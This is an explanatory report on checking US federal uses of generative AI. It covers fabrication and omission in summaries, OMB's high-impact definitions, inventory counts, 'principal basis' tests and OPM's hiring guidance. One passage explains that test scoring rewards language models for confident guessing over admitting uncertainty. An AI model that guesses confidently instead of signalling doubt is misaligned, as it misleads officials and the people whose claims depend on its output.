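# How Much Checking Government Use of Generative AI Needs, and How Governments Decide

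## What governments use generative AI for, and what it means to check it

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or code in response to an instruction, called a prompt. Government offices use it to draft letters, summarise long files, translate documents, write computer code and answer questions from staff and the public. Mistakes in some of these tasks do little harm. A clumsy draft of a meeting invitation, for example, takes its author a minute to fix. Other tasks affect whether a person gets a pension, a visa or the right medicine, and an error that is missed at first can take months to correct or may never be noticed.

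Governments sort their uses of AI by stakes, meaning how bad the consequences of an undetected error would be, who would bear them, and how hard they would be to undo. Higher stakes bring stricter duties, many of which are forms of checking. Agencies apply this sorting to use cases. A use case is one specific purpose for which an agency uses AI, so the same chatbot can serve several use cases with very different stakes.

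Governments use generative AI for a wide range of tasks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for the US Congress. Its report *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) describes a coding assistant at Customs and Border Protection, a translation system under development at the immigration service, and a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) project to produce summary diagnostic reports from medical images. *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026) reports that VA's inspector general uses Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other inspection records. FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office has released a trial chatbot that answers questions about public data on the federal workforce.

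### How a language model produces text

These systems produce text with a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) explains that the model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. After the words "The claimant must return the form by", a model might give "Friday" a probability of 20% and "March" 10%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens.

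In practice, the software adjusts the probabilities and usually draws each token from them partly at random, rather than always taking the most probable one. The same prompt can therefore produce different text each time, so one good answer does not show that the next will be good.

These probabilities describe which text is likely to come next. They reflect truth only to the extent that training has made true sentences more probable than false ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) treat this as a classification problem and argue that when nothing in the training data separates true statements on a subject from false ones, a model will output some of the false ones in the same fluent prose as the true ones.

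Their second point is that the usual way of grading language models rewards guessing. Suppose a test awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better than admitting ignorance whenever *p* is above zero. If a wrong answer lost *c* points, a guess would earn *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average and would score better only when *p* exceeded *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of three points, a guess would need more than a 75% chance of being right. Most tests of language models impose no such penalty, and developers tune their models to do well on them, so Kalai and colleagues want the scoring of the existing tests changed. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training on human ratings can reward a confident answer whether or not it is correct.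 Government staff therefore cannot take a confident tone as a sign that the model had good grounds for its answer.

Summarising a document is often safer because the facts are in the model's input. The software adds an instruction to summarise the document, and the model produces tokens one at a time as before. The document makes matching tokens far more probable, but patterns from training still influence the output, and no step in the basic procedure compares a finished sentence with the document. If a file exceeds the input's maximum length, the software has to cut it or process it in parts, and the summary cannot draw on whatever is cut.

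### Fabrication and omission

In an invented case, a claimant's disability benefits file runs to sixty pages. On one page, a doctor records lower back pain and orders a scan. On another, the agency tells the claimant to return a form by 14 March or lose the claim. A caseworker asks an AI assistant for a one-page summary.

If the summary states that the claimant has a herniated disc, that is a fabrication, which is generated content that appears as fact but is false or has no source. Nobody has made that diagnosis, but a sentence like it tends to follow mentions of back pain and a scan. People usually call such errors hallucinations, which GAO describes as outputs that seem plausible but are false. If the summary mentions the agency's letter but leaves out the date 14 March, that is an omission, which means the generated text drops relevant information from the source, even though every sentence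 in it may be true.

The two errors require different checks. The caseworker can find the fabrication by looking in the file for the page that supports each sentence of the summary. A one-page summary might have fifteen sentences, and a tool that attaches page references makes this faster. This method won't reveal the missing deadline, because no sentence in the summary mentions it. To find that, the caseworker has to read the file, or at least search it for things the summary should include, and reading the file is the work the summary was meant to save. A rule to "check the facts" in generated text therefore mostly addresses fabrication.

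The errors also harm the claimant differently. The invented diagnosis could lead the agency to pay a benefit that it later demands back. The missing date could lead it to close a valid claim, and the claimant would find out only when the money didn't arrive.

### Four kinds of checking

"We check the AI" can mean at least four things, and officials and vendors often slide between them.

An agency can test a system before using it. The benefits office might run the summariser on 500 old files whose contents its staff already know, and find that ten summaries left out a deadline. This 2% error rate would help the office decide whether to buy the product. If the office then handles 40,000 files a year and the rate holds, about 800 claimants a year will have a summary that leaves out a deadline, but the test cannot identify which claimants they will be.

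To find them, a person or a program has to check the individual output before anyone relies on it, in this case by comparing the summary with the file. Verification is any step that establishes whether a generated output is correct, complete and supported by its sources. When a person does it before the output is used, it is called human review. A simple program could also do part of the checking by listing every date in the file and flagging those absent from the summary, which would catch the 14 March problem with very little effort but miss the herniated disc.

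Overseeing a decision is also a separate task. A supervisor who signs the letter closing the claim is supposed to judge whether the record justifies closing it, and can refuse to sign. But a supervisor who has read only the summary will see that the claimant never returned a form, and not that the deadline has yet to pass. The supervisor can then approve the closure without anyone having checked the summary against the file. Much of the confusion about keeping "a human in the loop" arises because the phrase covers both the caseworker who opens the file and the supervisor who does not.

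Last, an agency can monitor a system after deployment, for instance by reviewing a sample of summaries each month and logging complaints and successful appeals. Monitoring can reveal that errors have risen since the vendor changed the model, which no earlier test could have shown. But it detects patterns in errors that have already happened, so claimants in the first month's sample will have received their letters before the agency reviews their summaries.

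The US government's reporting on AI separates some of these activities. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies, collects a yearly inventory of their AI use cases. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has separate questions on testing before deployment, ongoing monitoring, fail-safes and appeals, which apply only to deployed uses that an agency classes as high-impact. It has no question on whether anyone checks individual outputs. The 2024 inventory had a more relevant question, on whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, and agencies answered no for more than 60% of entries. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, compared three years of these records and found that OMB had dropped that question for 2025. They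 also found, from a close reading of entries for the more sensitive uses, that agencies often named a person who could review or correct an output but rarely explained how that person weighed it against other evidence. The public record therefore contains much more information about who can intervene than about verification.

### The scale of use

Many governments publish lists of their algorithms. Das and colleagues cite a 2024 survey that found 69 active public repositories worldwide. The American inventory is among the largest. Its 2025 edition contains 3,611 use cases from 56 submitting agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts only 41 agencies with individual entries. The counts may differ because agencies that use no AI, or only everyday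 commercial tools, also have to notify OMB.

Press reports of the growth since 2024 disagree because they start from different 2024 counts, though both calculations are correct. Government Executive gives an increase of 105%, from 1,757 use cases, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70%. In *AI in Action* (2025), Martorana, then the government's chief information officer, announced more than 1,700 uses from 37 agencies on 15 January 2025. OMB was still adding submissions, and by 23 January its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) had reached 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. The 105% figure compares a complete 2025 list with an incomplete 2024 one, so the lower figure, 69% before rounding, is better.

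Even that overstates the change in what agencies do. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and a NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun to include research and development projects it had previously left out. Without NASA, the total rises from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51%. Not every entry is a system in use. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent reconstruction of OMB's file, counts 1,040 deployed uses, 1,479 in pre-deployment, 440 in pilots and 314 already retired. The rest have no usable stage.

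In other ways the inventory undercounts AI use, since it excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Some agencies were also late to comply. The Small Business Administration has used AI since at least 2021 but did not comply with the inventory law until spring 2026, according to a GAO review reported by FedScoop.

Generative AI is harder to count because the inventory covers every kind of AI, including fraud scores and image recognition. GAO reviewed the entries of 11 agencies and confirmed with most of them which ones were generative. It found 32 in 2023 and 282 in 2024. Of those 282, 61% supported internal work such as writing and searching for information, 15% were for government services and 9% were for health and medicine. More than half were still being planned, purchased or developed. This remains GAO's latest count of generative uses, and its April 2026 report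 on AI purchasing, *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements*, still relied on the growth in overall AI use from 2023 to 2024. The 2025 inventory asks for the type of AI, and Das and colleagues found that generative AI made up 58.2% of the 394 information technology entries. That would be roughly 230 generative uses in information technology alone across the government, not far below the 282 GAO found for all purposes at 11 agencies a year earlier.

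The most common generative uses mostly fall outside these numbers. OMB lets agencies report twenty everyday uses of commercial AI in bulk, including writing first drafts, summarising long reports, transcribing meetings and generating code. An agency ticks one box for each use, even if thousands of employees do it, though any high-impact use needs its own entry. In 2025, 86.7% of agencies reported using commercial AI to summarise long reports, up from 39.0% the year before, though Das and colleagues attribute some of the rise to the new tick-box format. Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, said at a FedScoop event that more than three quarters of the large agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. For most of this use, there is no record of what people summarise or what they do with the result.

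### What checking costs

Checking takes time from the same people the tools are supposed to relieve. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an official at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after cuts to staff and contractors (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to do the work and report back, with minimal access rights and continuous monitoring of the networks and tools. This would replace human review with a different kind of checking. Network monitoring may well catch an agent that opens files it shouldn't, but it will not catch a summary that omits a deadline.

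The time saved is small enough that checking can use it all up. An official at the State Department estimated at the same conference that the department's chatbot, StateChat, saves its users about two hours a week. If that figure leaves out checking, an employee who generates twenty pieces of text a week would use up the two hours by spending six minutes checking each one. Six minutes would be far too short to find an omission in a benefits file, but unreasonably long for checking a note to a colleague about next week's agenda.

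A uniform rule is therefore wrong for one of these cases. If staff must compare every generated text with its source, they have to check internal newsletters as well as benefits files, and employees under pressure will start to skim both. If the rule requires only a glance at each text, that is enough for the newsletters, but the claimant with the 14 March deadline loses the claim. An agency needs to know how much checking each use requires, and of what kind, and whether governments' categories direct that effort to the uses where an undetected error would do the most harm.

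## How the United States defines high-impact uses of AI

US federal agencies sort their uses of AI into high-impact uses and all others. OMB set out the current definition of high-impact in memo M-25-21 of 3 April 2025, titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. For a high-impact use, an agency must carry out minimum practices, such as testing before deployment and human oversight, or stop using the AI. For other uses, the memo requires little beyond an agency-wide policy on generative AI. How much checking a benefits office must do on an AI summariser therefore depends heavily on whether its use counts as high-impact.

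### From two categories to one

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, the Biden administration's memo of 28 March 2024 (OMB, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The earlier memo defined two categories of AI. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or organisation that had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, liberties or privacy, their equal opportunities, or their access to critical government services. It was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

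"Principal basis" is meant to separate output on which a decision rests from output that merely feeds into an official's own judgment of the record, though people dispute where that line falls. OMB kept the phrase in 2025 and merged the two categories. High-impact AI is now AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six interests:

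1. the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organisation
2. their access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
3. their access to essential services or resources that the government provides
4. people's health and safety
5. public safety or critical infrastructure
6. strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

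The first three interests come from the old rights-impacting definition and the rest from the safety-impacting one. The merged definition no longer includes the environment as a protected interest. The 2024 definition counted voting infrastructure as critical infrastructure, but the 2025 memo does not mention elections. The old definition also covered safety uses that merely had the potential for a significant impact, wording that the 2025 memo omits.

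The new wording is wider in one respect, because the decision no longer has to concern a specific person or organisation. For example, an agency might rely on a chatbot's analysis to write a general rule on who qualifies for a grant. That use would have fallen outside the rights-impacting definition, but it could now be high-impact if the rule affects people's access to an important programme.

### Two routes into the category

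A use can be high-impact by meeting the general definition or by serving one of 15 purposes that OMB presumes to be high-impact. The list is not exhaustive, so agencies have to apply the definition to uses not on it. A use can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision.

The table groups the 15 purposes and gives examples of generated text that might serve them.

| Group | Purposes presumed high-impact | Possible generated text |
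|---|---|---|
| Physical safety and security (6) | Safety-critical functions of infrastructure and emergency services; movement of robots and vehicles; attack and active defence; hazardous chemicals and biological agents; design and testing of equipment whose failure would endanger people; access to government facilities | Control software, engineering documents |
| Enforcement, surveillance and speech (4) | Police work such as identifying suspects and monitoring social media; biometric identification in public places; sanctions and trade controls; limits on protected speech | A summary of a suspect's posts |
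| Health care (1) | Diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment; medical devices; allocation of care and control of costs in health insurance | A draft diagnosis, a record summary |
| Immigration (1) | Preparing or deciding risk assessments of foreign nationals who seek entry or asylum | A draft assessment |
| Benefits and services (1) | Applications, eligibility, fraud detection and penalties | A summary of a claimant's file |
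| Federal employment (1) | Screening, hiring, pay, performance, discipline and dismissal | A comparison of job applicants |
| Translation (1) | Translation where the responses are legally binding or the exchange directly informs a decision | An interview transcript in English |

Generated text is most likely to appear in the uses in the last five rows. The immigration entry covers preparing an assessment as well as deciding on it, so it can include a generated draft even when an officer makes the decision. The benefits entry also covers people's ability to apply, so it could include a chatbot that helps them fill in a form.

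Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact in the 2025 inventory. Government Executive reports that summarising text and running chatbots were common among both high-impact and low-impact uses, so the technique alone doesn't determine the classification.

The 2024 memo had longer lists, with 14 safety-impacting and 14 rights-impacting purposes, and medicine was on both. Besides elections, OMB dropped the entry on education, which had covered cheating detection, admissions and eligibility for student aid. It also dropped emotion detection, choosing whom to audit, and decisions about child custody and protection. FedScoop noted from OMB's inventory guidance that OMB had also removed copying a person's voice or likeness without consent.

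A use removed from the list of presumed high-impact uses can still meet the definition. Access to education remains one of the protected interests, so a tool that decides who gets student aid could well be high-impact, and the list's entry on federal benefits and loans may also cover it. No entry covers a tool that flags students for cheating, so the agency has to recognise the risk itself.

OMB also changed how much AI must affect a decision for the list to apply. Under M-24-10, the presumption covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. The list in M-25-21 covers AI that "serves as a principal basis" for an agency decision or action. For example, a tool might write short summaries of job applications for a manager, who then reads ten of the applications in full and interviews those people. The summaries significantly influence who gets the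 job because they determine which applications the manager reads, so the presumption would have applied in 2024. Now the agency can argue that it doesn't apply, because the manager's decision is based on the full applications and the interviews. Hiring is still on the list, but the agency has to judge for itself how much the decision depends on the AI.

### Rebutting the presumption

An agency can decide that a use on the list is not high-impact. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer, the senior official in charge of an agency's AI, could make this decision. The officer could not delegate it, needed a documented risk assessment of the particular system and its context, and had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days.

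The current procedure is lighter. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" makes the determination and notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing. The usual ground, described in an OMB footnote, would be that the AI is part of a process in a listed area but its output is not a principal basis for the decision. The Chief AI Officer can overrule the determination at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination and the reasons for it, as far as the law allows. If it has no determinations, it must say so publicly.

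The memo is less clear about what OMB receives. The main text requires Chief AI Officers to supply determinations on request, while a table of deadlines at the end lists annual reports sent directly to OMB.

The lighter procedure gives more of the decision to officials who may want to use the tool. They know best what the tool does, but they also have the most to gain from avoiding the extra duties. How well this works depends largely on whether the Chief AI Officer reads the notices and whether the public summaries contain enough detail for outsiders to challenge them.

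Agencies fairly often decide that a system presumed to be high-impact is not. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 110 such systems in the 2025 data, about one for every four that agencies classed as high-impact. The figure may miss uses that agencies never regarded as subject to the presumption. FedScoop found that agencies vary substantially in how they disclose high-impact uses. Some variation is expected because agencies do different work, but it could also mean that two agencies would classify the same tool differently.

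### What the rules do not cover

M-25-21 does not apply to AI that is part of a national security system, a legal term for systems used in areas such as intelligence, military command and weapons. Other policies govern those systems. Intelligence agencies are also exempt from the high-impact rules for their other AI, although OMB encourages them to follow the minimum practices. The Defense Department is left out of the inventory, but it must follow the high-impact rules for its AI outside national security systems.

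M-24-10 exempts national security systems. Some people who commented on the draft feared that an agency could escape the rules by attaching a minor national security purpose to a system for policing or immigration. OMB responded in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that federal law limits which systems qualify for the exemption, and that the executive order behind the memo ruled out covering those that do.

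OMB also declined to extend the rules to state and local governments that run federally funded programmes. This leaves a large gap for benefits programmes, because states administer food assistance and Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A state office could use the same summariser as a federal office, on similar files, and have no duties under the memo.

### The argument over breadth

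OMB's 2023 draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, was broader than either final memo. It defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output served as "a basis" for a decision, without requiring that basis to be "principal". Its lists covered AI that would "control or meaningfully influence" an outcome.

Adi, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, objected that the rights-impacting definition would cover virtually all AI systems and deter agencies from adopting useful tools. SIIA asked OMB to exclude AI that was "incidental or ancillary" to a decision and to limit safety-impacting AI to risks of death or serious physical injury. It accepted that AI used to decide who loses food assistance belonged in the rights-impacting category.

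The draft's wording partly justified the objection. When an official uses a search tool to find the regulation cited in a refusal letter, the tool supplies "a basis" for the refusal in the ordinary sense, but few people would want an impact assessment for every search tool.

Civil society groups wanted longer and clearer lists. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2023) asked OMB to keep every entry on its list and to add surveillance in immigration enforcement and public housing, and uses that target union organising. It also wanted worked examples, because even experts struggle to recognise risky uses. In a study it cited, graduate-level computer scientists judged poorly whom an AI system put at risk and what would cause the harm. This is a good argument for having a list at all, since a general definition works only if officials notice that a use meets it.

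Data & Society, a research institute, made a related case for the presumption in its *Response to the Request for Comments* (2023). It argued that OMB had in effect already assessed the risks of uses with known harms, which would spare agencies the work. It also wanted to keep the words "meaningfully influence", because a human is often involved when a decision affects someone's rights. If the category covered only AI that made the decision itself, it would exclude many of the uses that had caused harm.

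SIIA and Data & Society could agree about AI that decides who gets a benefit. They disagreed about AI that informs an official who then decides, which is how most generated summaries are used.

The final 2024 memo changed "a basis" to "a principal basis" and "meaningfully influence" to "significantly influence". Both changes moved the definition partway towards industry's position. The memo also included some of the additions civil society had asked for, including the monitoring of public housing tenants and a wider entry on immigration risk assessments.

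In its response to the 208 submissions, OMB acknowledged complaints that the definitions could cover harmless uses, and wrote that it had adjusted the language "to clarify the intended scope". It gave no separate reason for adding "principal". The complaints about breadth are the most likely explanation, but this is an inference.

OMB said it kept a general definition alongside the lists, rather than writing an exhaustive list, because AI changes quickly and agencies' work is too varied. It also rejected a scale of high, limited and low risk like the European Union's because it considered its own approach more streamlined. Elsewhere in the response, it said that a text summariser, for example, needs very different testing for news articles than for veterans' benefit applications.

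In 2025 OMB moved further towards SIIA's position by applying the "principal basis" condition to the list as well. It also removed the entry on monitoring tenants. The 445 high-impact uses are about 12% of the 2025 inventory, far from "virtually all", but agencies identified them under wording much narrower than what SIIA had criticised.

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, nevertheless find the two administrations' memos largely continuous. Both memos define AI the same way, attach duties to particular uses, and require agencies to stop using AI that does not comply. Friedler and Selbst also judge that the memos cover largely the same range of AI, even though the new one drops elections and education from its lists. The main changes they identify are that the new memo moves towards general risk regulation, ending individuals' rights to notice and to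 opt out, and gives lower priority to equity and discrimination. The new memo is also about a third shorter, and they often cannot tell whether a cut was a change of policy or just editing. Friedler contributed to the Biden memo while working at the White House, and so has inside knowledge but also some stake in its legacy.

Their finding is convincing for the subjects the two memos cover, since health care, policing, immigration, benefits and hiring were on the lists in 2024 and still are. It is less convincing for generated text, because the new condition on the list matters most for AI that informs an official's decision without making it.

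### Three test cases

A press officer might ask a chatbot to draft an announcement of a passport office's new opening hours. If the hours are wrong, some people will make a wasted trip, but the use is not high-impact because no decision about anyone's rights or safety depends on the draft and nothing on the list covers it.

A press release about a food recall is harder to classify. If the draft gives the wrong batch number, people may eat contaminated food. But the agency decided on the recall because of laboratory tests, and the AI only wrote the announcement. One could argue that publishing the release is an action that affects health, and that the generated text is its principal basis. An agency could also reasonably conclude that the release is not a high-impact use, because the AI played no part in the decision to recall the food. The definition is about decisions and actions, so it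 is hard to apply when the harm comes from wrong information.

The translated asylum interview is a much clearer case. An officer questions an applicant through an AI translation tool, and the answers directly inform the asylum decision, so the tool is on the list. The officer has to judge whether the applicant's account is credible and may have only the translation to go on. If the applicant says that soldiers took an uncle and the tool translates the word as "father", the account no longer matches the written application, and the officer may conclude that the applicant is lying.

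Under M-24-10, the entry for live translation applied only when no competent interpreter was present. M-25-21 has no such condition, so to show that the use is not high-impact, an agency with an interpreter in the room would now have to argue that the officer relies on the interpreter and that the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision.

An AI-generated summary of a medical record may or may not meet the definition, depending on how a doctor uses it. Suppose a doctor at a veterans' hospital reads one before choosing a drug, and it omits an allergy. Treatment is on the list, and the error could kill the patient. If the doctor has ten minutes and reads only the summary, it is probably a principal basis for the choice of drug. If the doctor also opens the record and asks the patient about allergies, the agency can reasonably argue that the summary is not a principal basis.

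The same summary could go to an official deciding a disability claim, in which case the entry on benefits would apply, or to an administrator planning next month's clinics, in which case probably no entry would. To classify the summariser, the agency has to know who reads the summaries, what those readers decide, and whether they also read the record.

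## When an AI output counts as the basis of a decision

Most disputes over classification are about whether an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision. OMB did not define that phrase in its 2024 or 2025 memo.

OMB's M-25-21 indicates that human sign-off alone does not exempt an agency from the duties. It also indicates that AI can be used in a high-impact process, such as hiring, without being a principal basis for the official's decision. OMB does not explain how to tell when an output is a principal basis.

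The word "a" in "a principal basis" also affects which outputs count. In early 2025, Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* argued that such a basis need only be an important factor in a decision, not the predominant one. On that reading, a decision can have two principal bases, such as an AI summary and the file it summarises. According to the same article, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) read the phrase more narrowly and often seemed to place a tool outside the category once a person reviewed the output.

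### Three possible tests

There are at least three ways to decide whether an output is a principal basis.

- **Outcome:** would the official have decided differently without the output?
- **Reliance:** did the official depend on the output in reaching a view?
- **Justification:** if someone deleted the output from the file, would the recorded reasons for the decision still stand?

The tests usually agree, but it is easy to think of cases where they don't. Suppose a veteran applies for a federal job and uploads eighty pages of documents. An AI tool finds a discharge certificate that the official would have missed. The official reads the certificate and grants the preference the law gives veterans. The tool changed the result, so its output counts as a basis for the decision under the outcome test. The justification test gives the more sensible answer that the output doesn't count, because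 the official based the decision on the certificate itself.

The outcome test can also be too lenient. Suppose the AI recommends rejecting an unlicensed applicant for a nursing post, and the official approves the rejection without opening the application. Any official would have rejected this applicant, so under the outcome test the output does not count as the basis of the decision. But the same official will presumably approve the next recommendation without checking it too, even if it is wrong. The output does count under the reliance and justification tests.

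Reliance is perhaps closest to what people ordinarily mean by a basis, but it concerns the official's state of mind, comes in degrees, and may be unclear even to the official. Friedler told FedScoop that high-impact systems often work by informing a human, and that whether the output is a principal basis "can be really hard to tell". She thought it much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question is easier to answer, but the tool that found the certificate would then count too.

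OMB's 2024 list of presumed uses was closest to the outcome test, since it covered AI that would "significantly influence" a result. The White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was broader and, as Friedler and Selbst point out, covered systems with the potential to "meaningfully impact" people. In the closing guidance of its 2025 memo, OMB still counts risks from AI that "merely informs" a decision or silently fails to act, but it applies the mandatory duties only where the output is a principal basis for the decision.

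### Reading the summary first

In a harder case, an agency wants to hire someone with a year's experience of auditing contracts. According to an AI summary of one application, the applicant has none. The official reads the summary first, then the full application. The applicant spent two years reviewing suppliers' claims for a hospital, which some officials would accept as contract auditing and others wouldn't. This official decides that it doesn't count, and writes a reason that cites the right page and the job's criteria. But the same official would have accepted the experience if they had read the application without the summary.

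The summary was a principal basis under the outcome test because it changed the result, but not under the justification test, because the written reason still supports the decision without it. If asked what they relied on, the official would honestly say the application, and might be wrong. OMB's 2024 memo called this danger automation bias, which it defined as a tendency to favour automated suggestions too heavily and to ignore or not look for contradictory information. The 2025 memo's definitions omit the term.

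A colleague who audits the file will find a complete review, an accurate page reference and a defensible conclusion. The summary's effect would show up only across many files, for example if the agency withheld summaries from half its officials and compared how often each group rejected borderline applicants. The agency could also have officials record a provisional view before they see the summary. That would keep their provisional view independent of the summary, but they would have to read the whole file first, so the summary would save them little time.

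### The OPM hiring memo

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has given the fullest official account of "principal basis". *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), issued by OPM's director on 27 August 2026, advises agencies that many common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. OPM consulted OMB, but the assessments are OPM's own views. M-25-21 prevails if it conflicts with OPM's advice, and each agency remains responsible for its own classifications.

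Kupor adopts the justification test. He argues that when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, that work supplies "the decision's own justification". But he says human oversight alone is not enough. An agency has to identify what actually justifies the decision in its documented workflow, and an AI output can be a principal basis even if a human formally approves it.

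He then applies the test to common tasks. The table runs from drafting a job announcement to scoring candidates.

| Use of AI | What generally keeps it out of the category | What makes it high-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting position descriptions and job announcements | The responsible official reviews and revises the draft against the governing standards before adopting it | The official adopts the draft without substantive, documented review |
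| Drafting job requirements, scoring plans and interview questions | Officials validate the draft against the job's actual duties before using it | Officials do not perform and document that validation |
| Screening résumés and eligibility documents | Outputs identify their source documents; the official can open them, reviews the whole package and justifies the result from it; the agency samples outputs for accuracy | Officials in practice approve outputs without independently reviewing the record |
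| Proposing rejections, or assessing candidates with written reasons | The reasons cite specific application material, and the official records an independent conclusion | The official's reasons merely restate the AI's |
| Scoring and ranking candidates | Each score traces to the adopted scoring plan and the applicant's own answers, so that an official can review and certify it | The official cannot trace or review the score, or the AI is the sole scorer with no reviewable basis |

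The second row matters because a mistake in the criteria can affect every later assessment. If a draft includes an invented requirement for five years' experience with some software, and the agency adopts it, every later rejection on that ground will follow the criteria correctly, and nothing in the applicants' files will reveal the mistake. Kupor therefore treats validating criteria before use as the safeguard for everyone assessed later.

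Screening is the first row in which the AI is used on individual applicants, and OMB presumes such uses to be high-impact. Kupor wants agencies to be especially careful with determinations that would remove someone from consideration. This makes sense because applicants the tool wrongly keeps will be reviewed again at the next stage, but those it wrongly removes probably won't be.

His conditions for screening also bring back part of the outcome test, because the agency must ensure that the official "would reach the same result" from the source documents. An official who had read the summary first would sincerely but mistakenly confirm this.

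Scoring is even harder to review independently. Suppose a scoring plan awards ten points for leading audits and six for taking part in them. A résumé says that the applicant "coordinated" audits, and the AI awards six. To check this score against the plan, the official has to decide what "coordinated" means here, which amounts to scoring the application again. Kupor allows the official to review a summary of how the score was derived. With a generative tool, that could mean reading the model's own explanation of its score. The explanation may cite real lines from the résumé, but it does not show that the model would award the same score on a second run.

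AI can speed up finding documents and writing up reasons, but an official who honours the conditions still has to read every application. If 300 people apply and each full application takes ten minutes to read, the reading takes fifty hours. If an agency reports that its tool has cut those fifty hours to five, its officials are spending one minute on each application and can hardly be reviewing the entire package. An agency could use time records to notice rubber-stamping with little effort.

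Kupor's table also covers a final check of the hiring file for missing papers or procedural errors before a job offer. That use stays out of the category if the tool only raises administrative points for staff to follow up and doesn't affect a candidate's ranking or eligibility. Staff must verify any flag that would remove a candidate. They also may not accept the absence of a flag in place of a required certification. This rule is useful because a tool that overlooks a problem produces no flag to check.

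### Does independent review justify the exemption?

OPM's position amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. A use of AI is high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects.
2. When an official independently reviews the record, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, that review supplies the justification.
3. An output that does not supply the justification is not a principal basis.
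4. The minimum practices, which include testing before deployment and ongoing monitoring, are mandatory only for high-impact uses.

It follows that M-25-21 does not require an agency to test or monitor AI whose outputs officials independently review.

One could reject the third premise by choosing a different test, but even someone who accepts it should worry about how an agency knows that the second premise applies. Whether officials review independently depends on how their office works when it has 300 applications and a deadline. The agency could find out by planting errors in some summaries and counting how many the officials catch, by tracking how often they depart from the AI's recommendations, or by comparing decisions made with and without the tool. These are all forms of testing or monitoring, so an agency that merely assumes its reviews are independent is excused from the work that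 might have shown they aren't.

An agency can gather the evidence voluntarily, so this isn't a logical circle, and OPM's safeguards partly address the problem. Kupor requires a documented factual basis for overcoming the presumption and asks for accuracy sampling in résumé screening. The memo's model determination commits the agency to reconsider if audits show that its review controls are not working as documented. OPM also plans to cover AI-assisted steps when it oversees agencies' hiring.

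Some checks apply to hiring tools whether or not they are classified as high-impact. Before deployment and periodically afterwards, agencies must verify that AI-assisted rating and ranking apply veterans' preference correctly, that the process is accessible to people with disabilities, and that staff process applicants' data only in authorised tools. They must also keep each hiring action auditable and maintain a way for people to contest adverse eligibility decisions.

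The safeguards have a gap, though, because sampling for accuracy tests only the AI, and the exemption depends on the officials' review. Suppose the tool gets 98% of 300 applications right and the officials approve everything it produces. The sample will show high accuracy, but about six applicants will receive a wrong result that nobody catches. Only an audit of the reviews would reveal that the officials were approving everything. Kupor sets no schedule for such audits, and no sample size or acceptable error rate for the sampling. Kupor also adds in a footnote that nothing in the memo is intended to impose stricter requirements than M-25-21. An agency could therefore skip the sampling, against OPM's advice, and still make its own determination under OMB's rules.

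Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026) that the guidance was generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. His main concern was that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome without counting as high-impact. He called the treatment of applicant evaluation the "most striking example" because summaries of candidates and recommendations about them will probably strongly affect who gets the job.

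By contrast, OPM's chief information officer, Starr, complains in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies were being "overly cautious" and often treated any AI in hiring as high-impact. He blames their incentives, because an employee who tries something new risks being accused of misusing AI, while the benefits of faster hiring go to others in the agency. Slow hiring also does harm, because applicants take other jobs while they wait, and federal hiring takes 87 days on average against a target of 80. In Starr's example, AI that highlights the relevant lines of a résumé supports a decision without becoming its basis, as long as the official considers the whole package.

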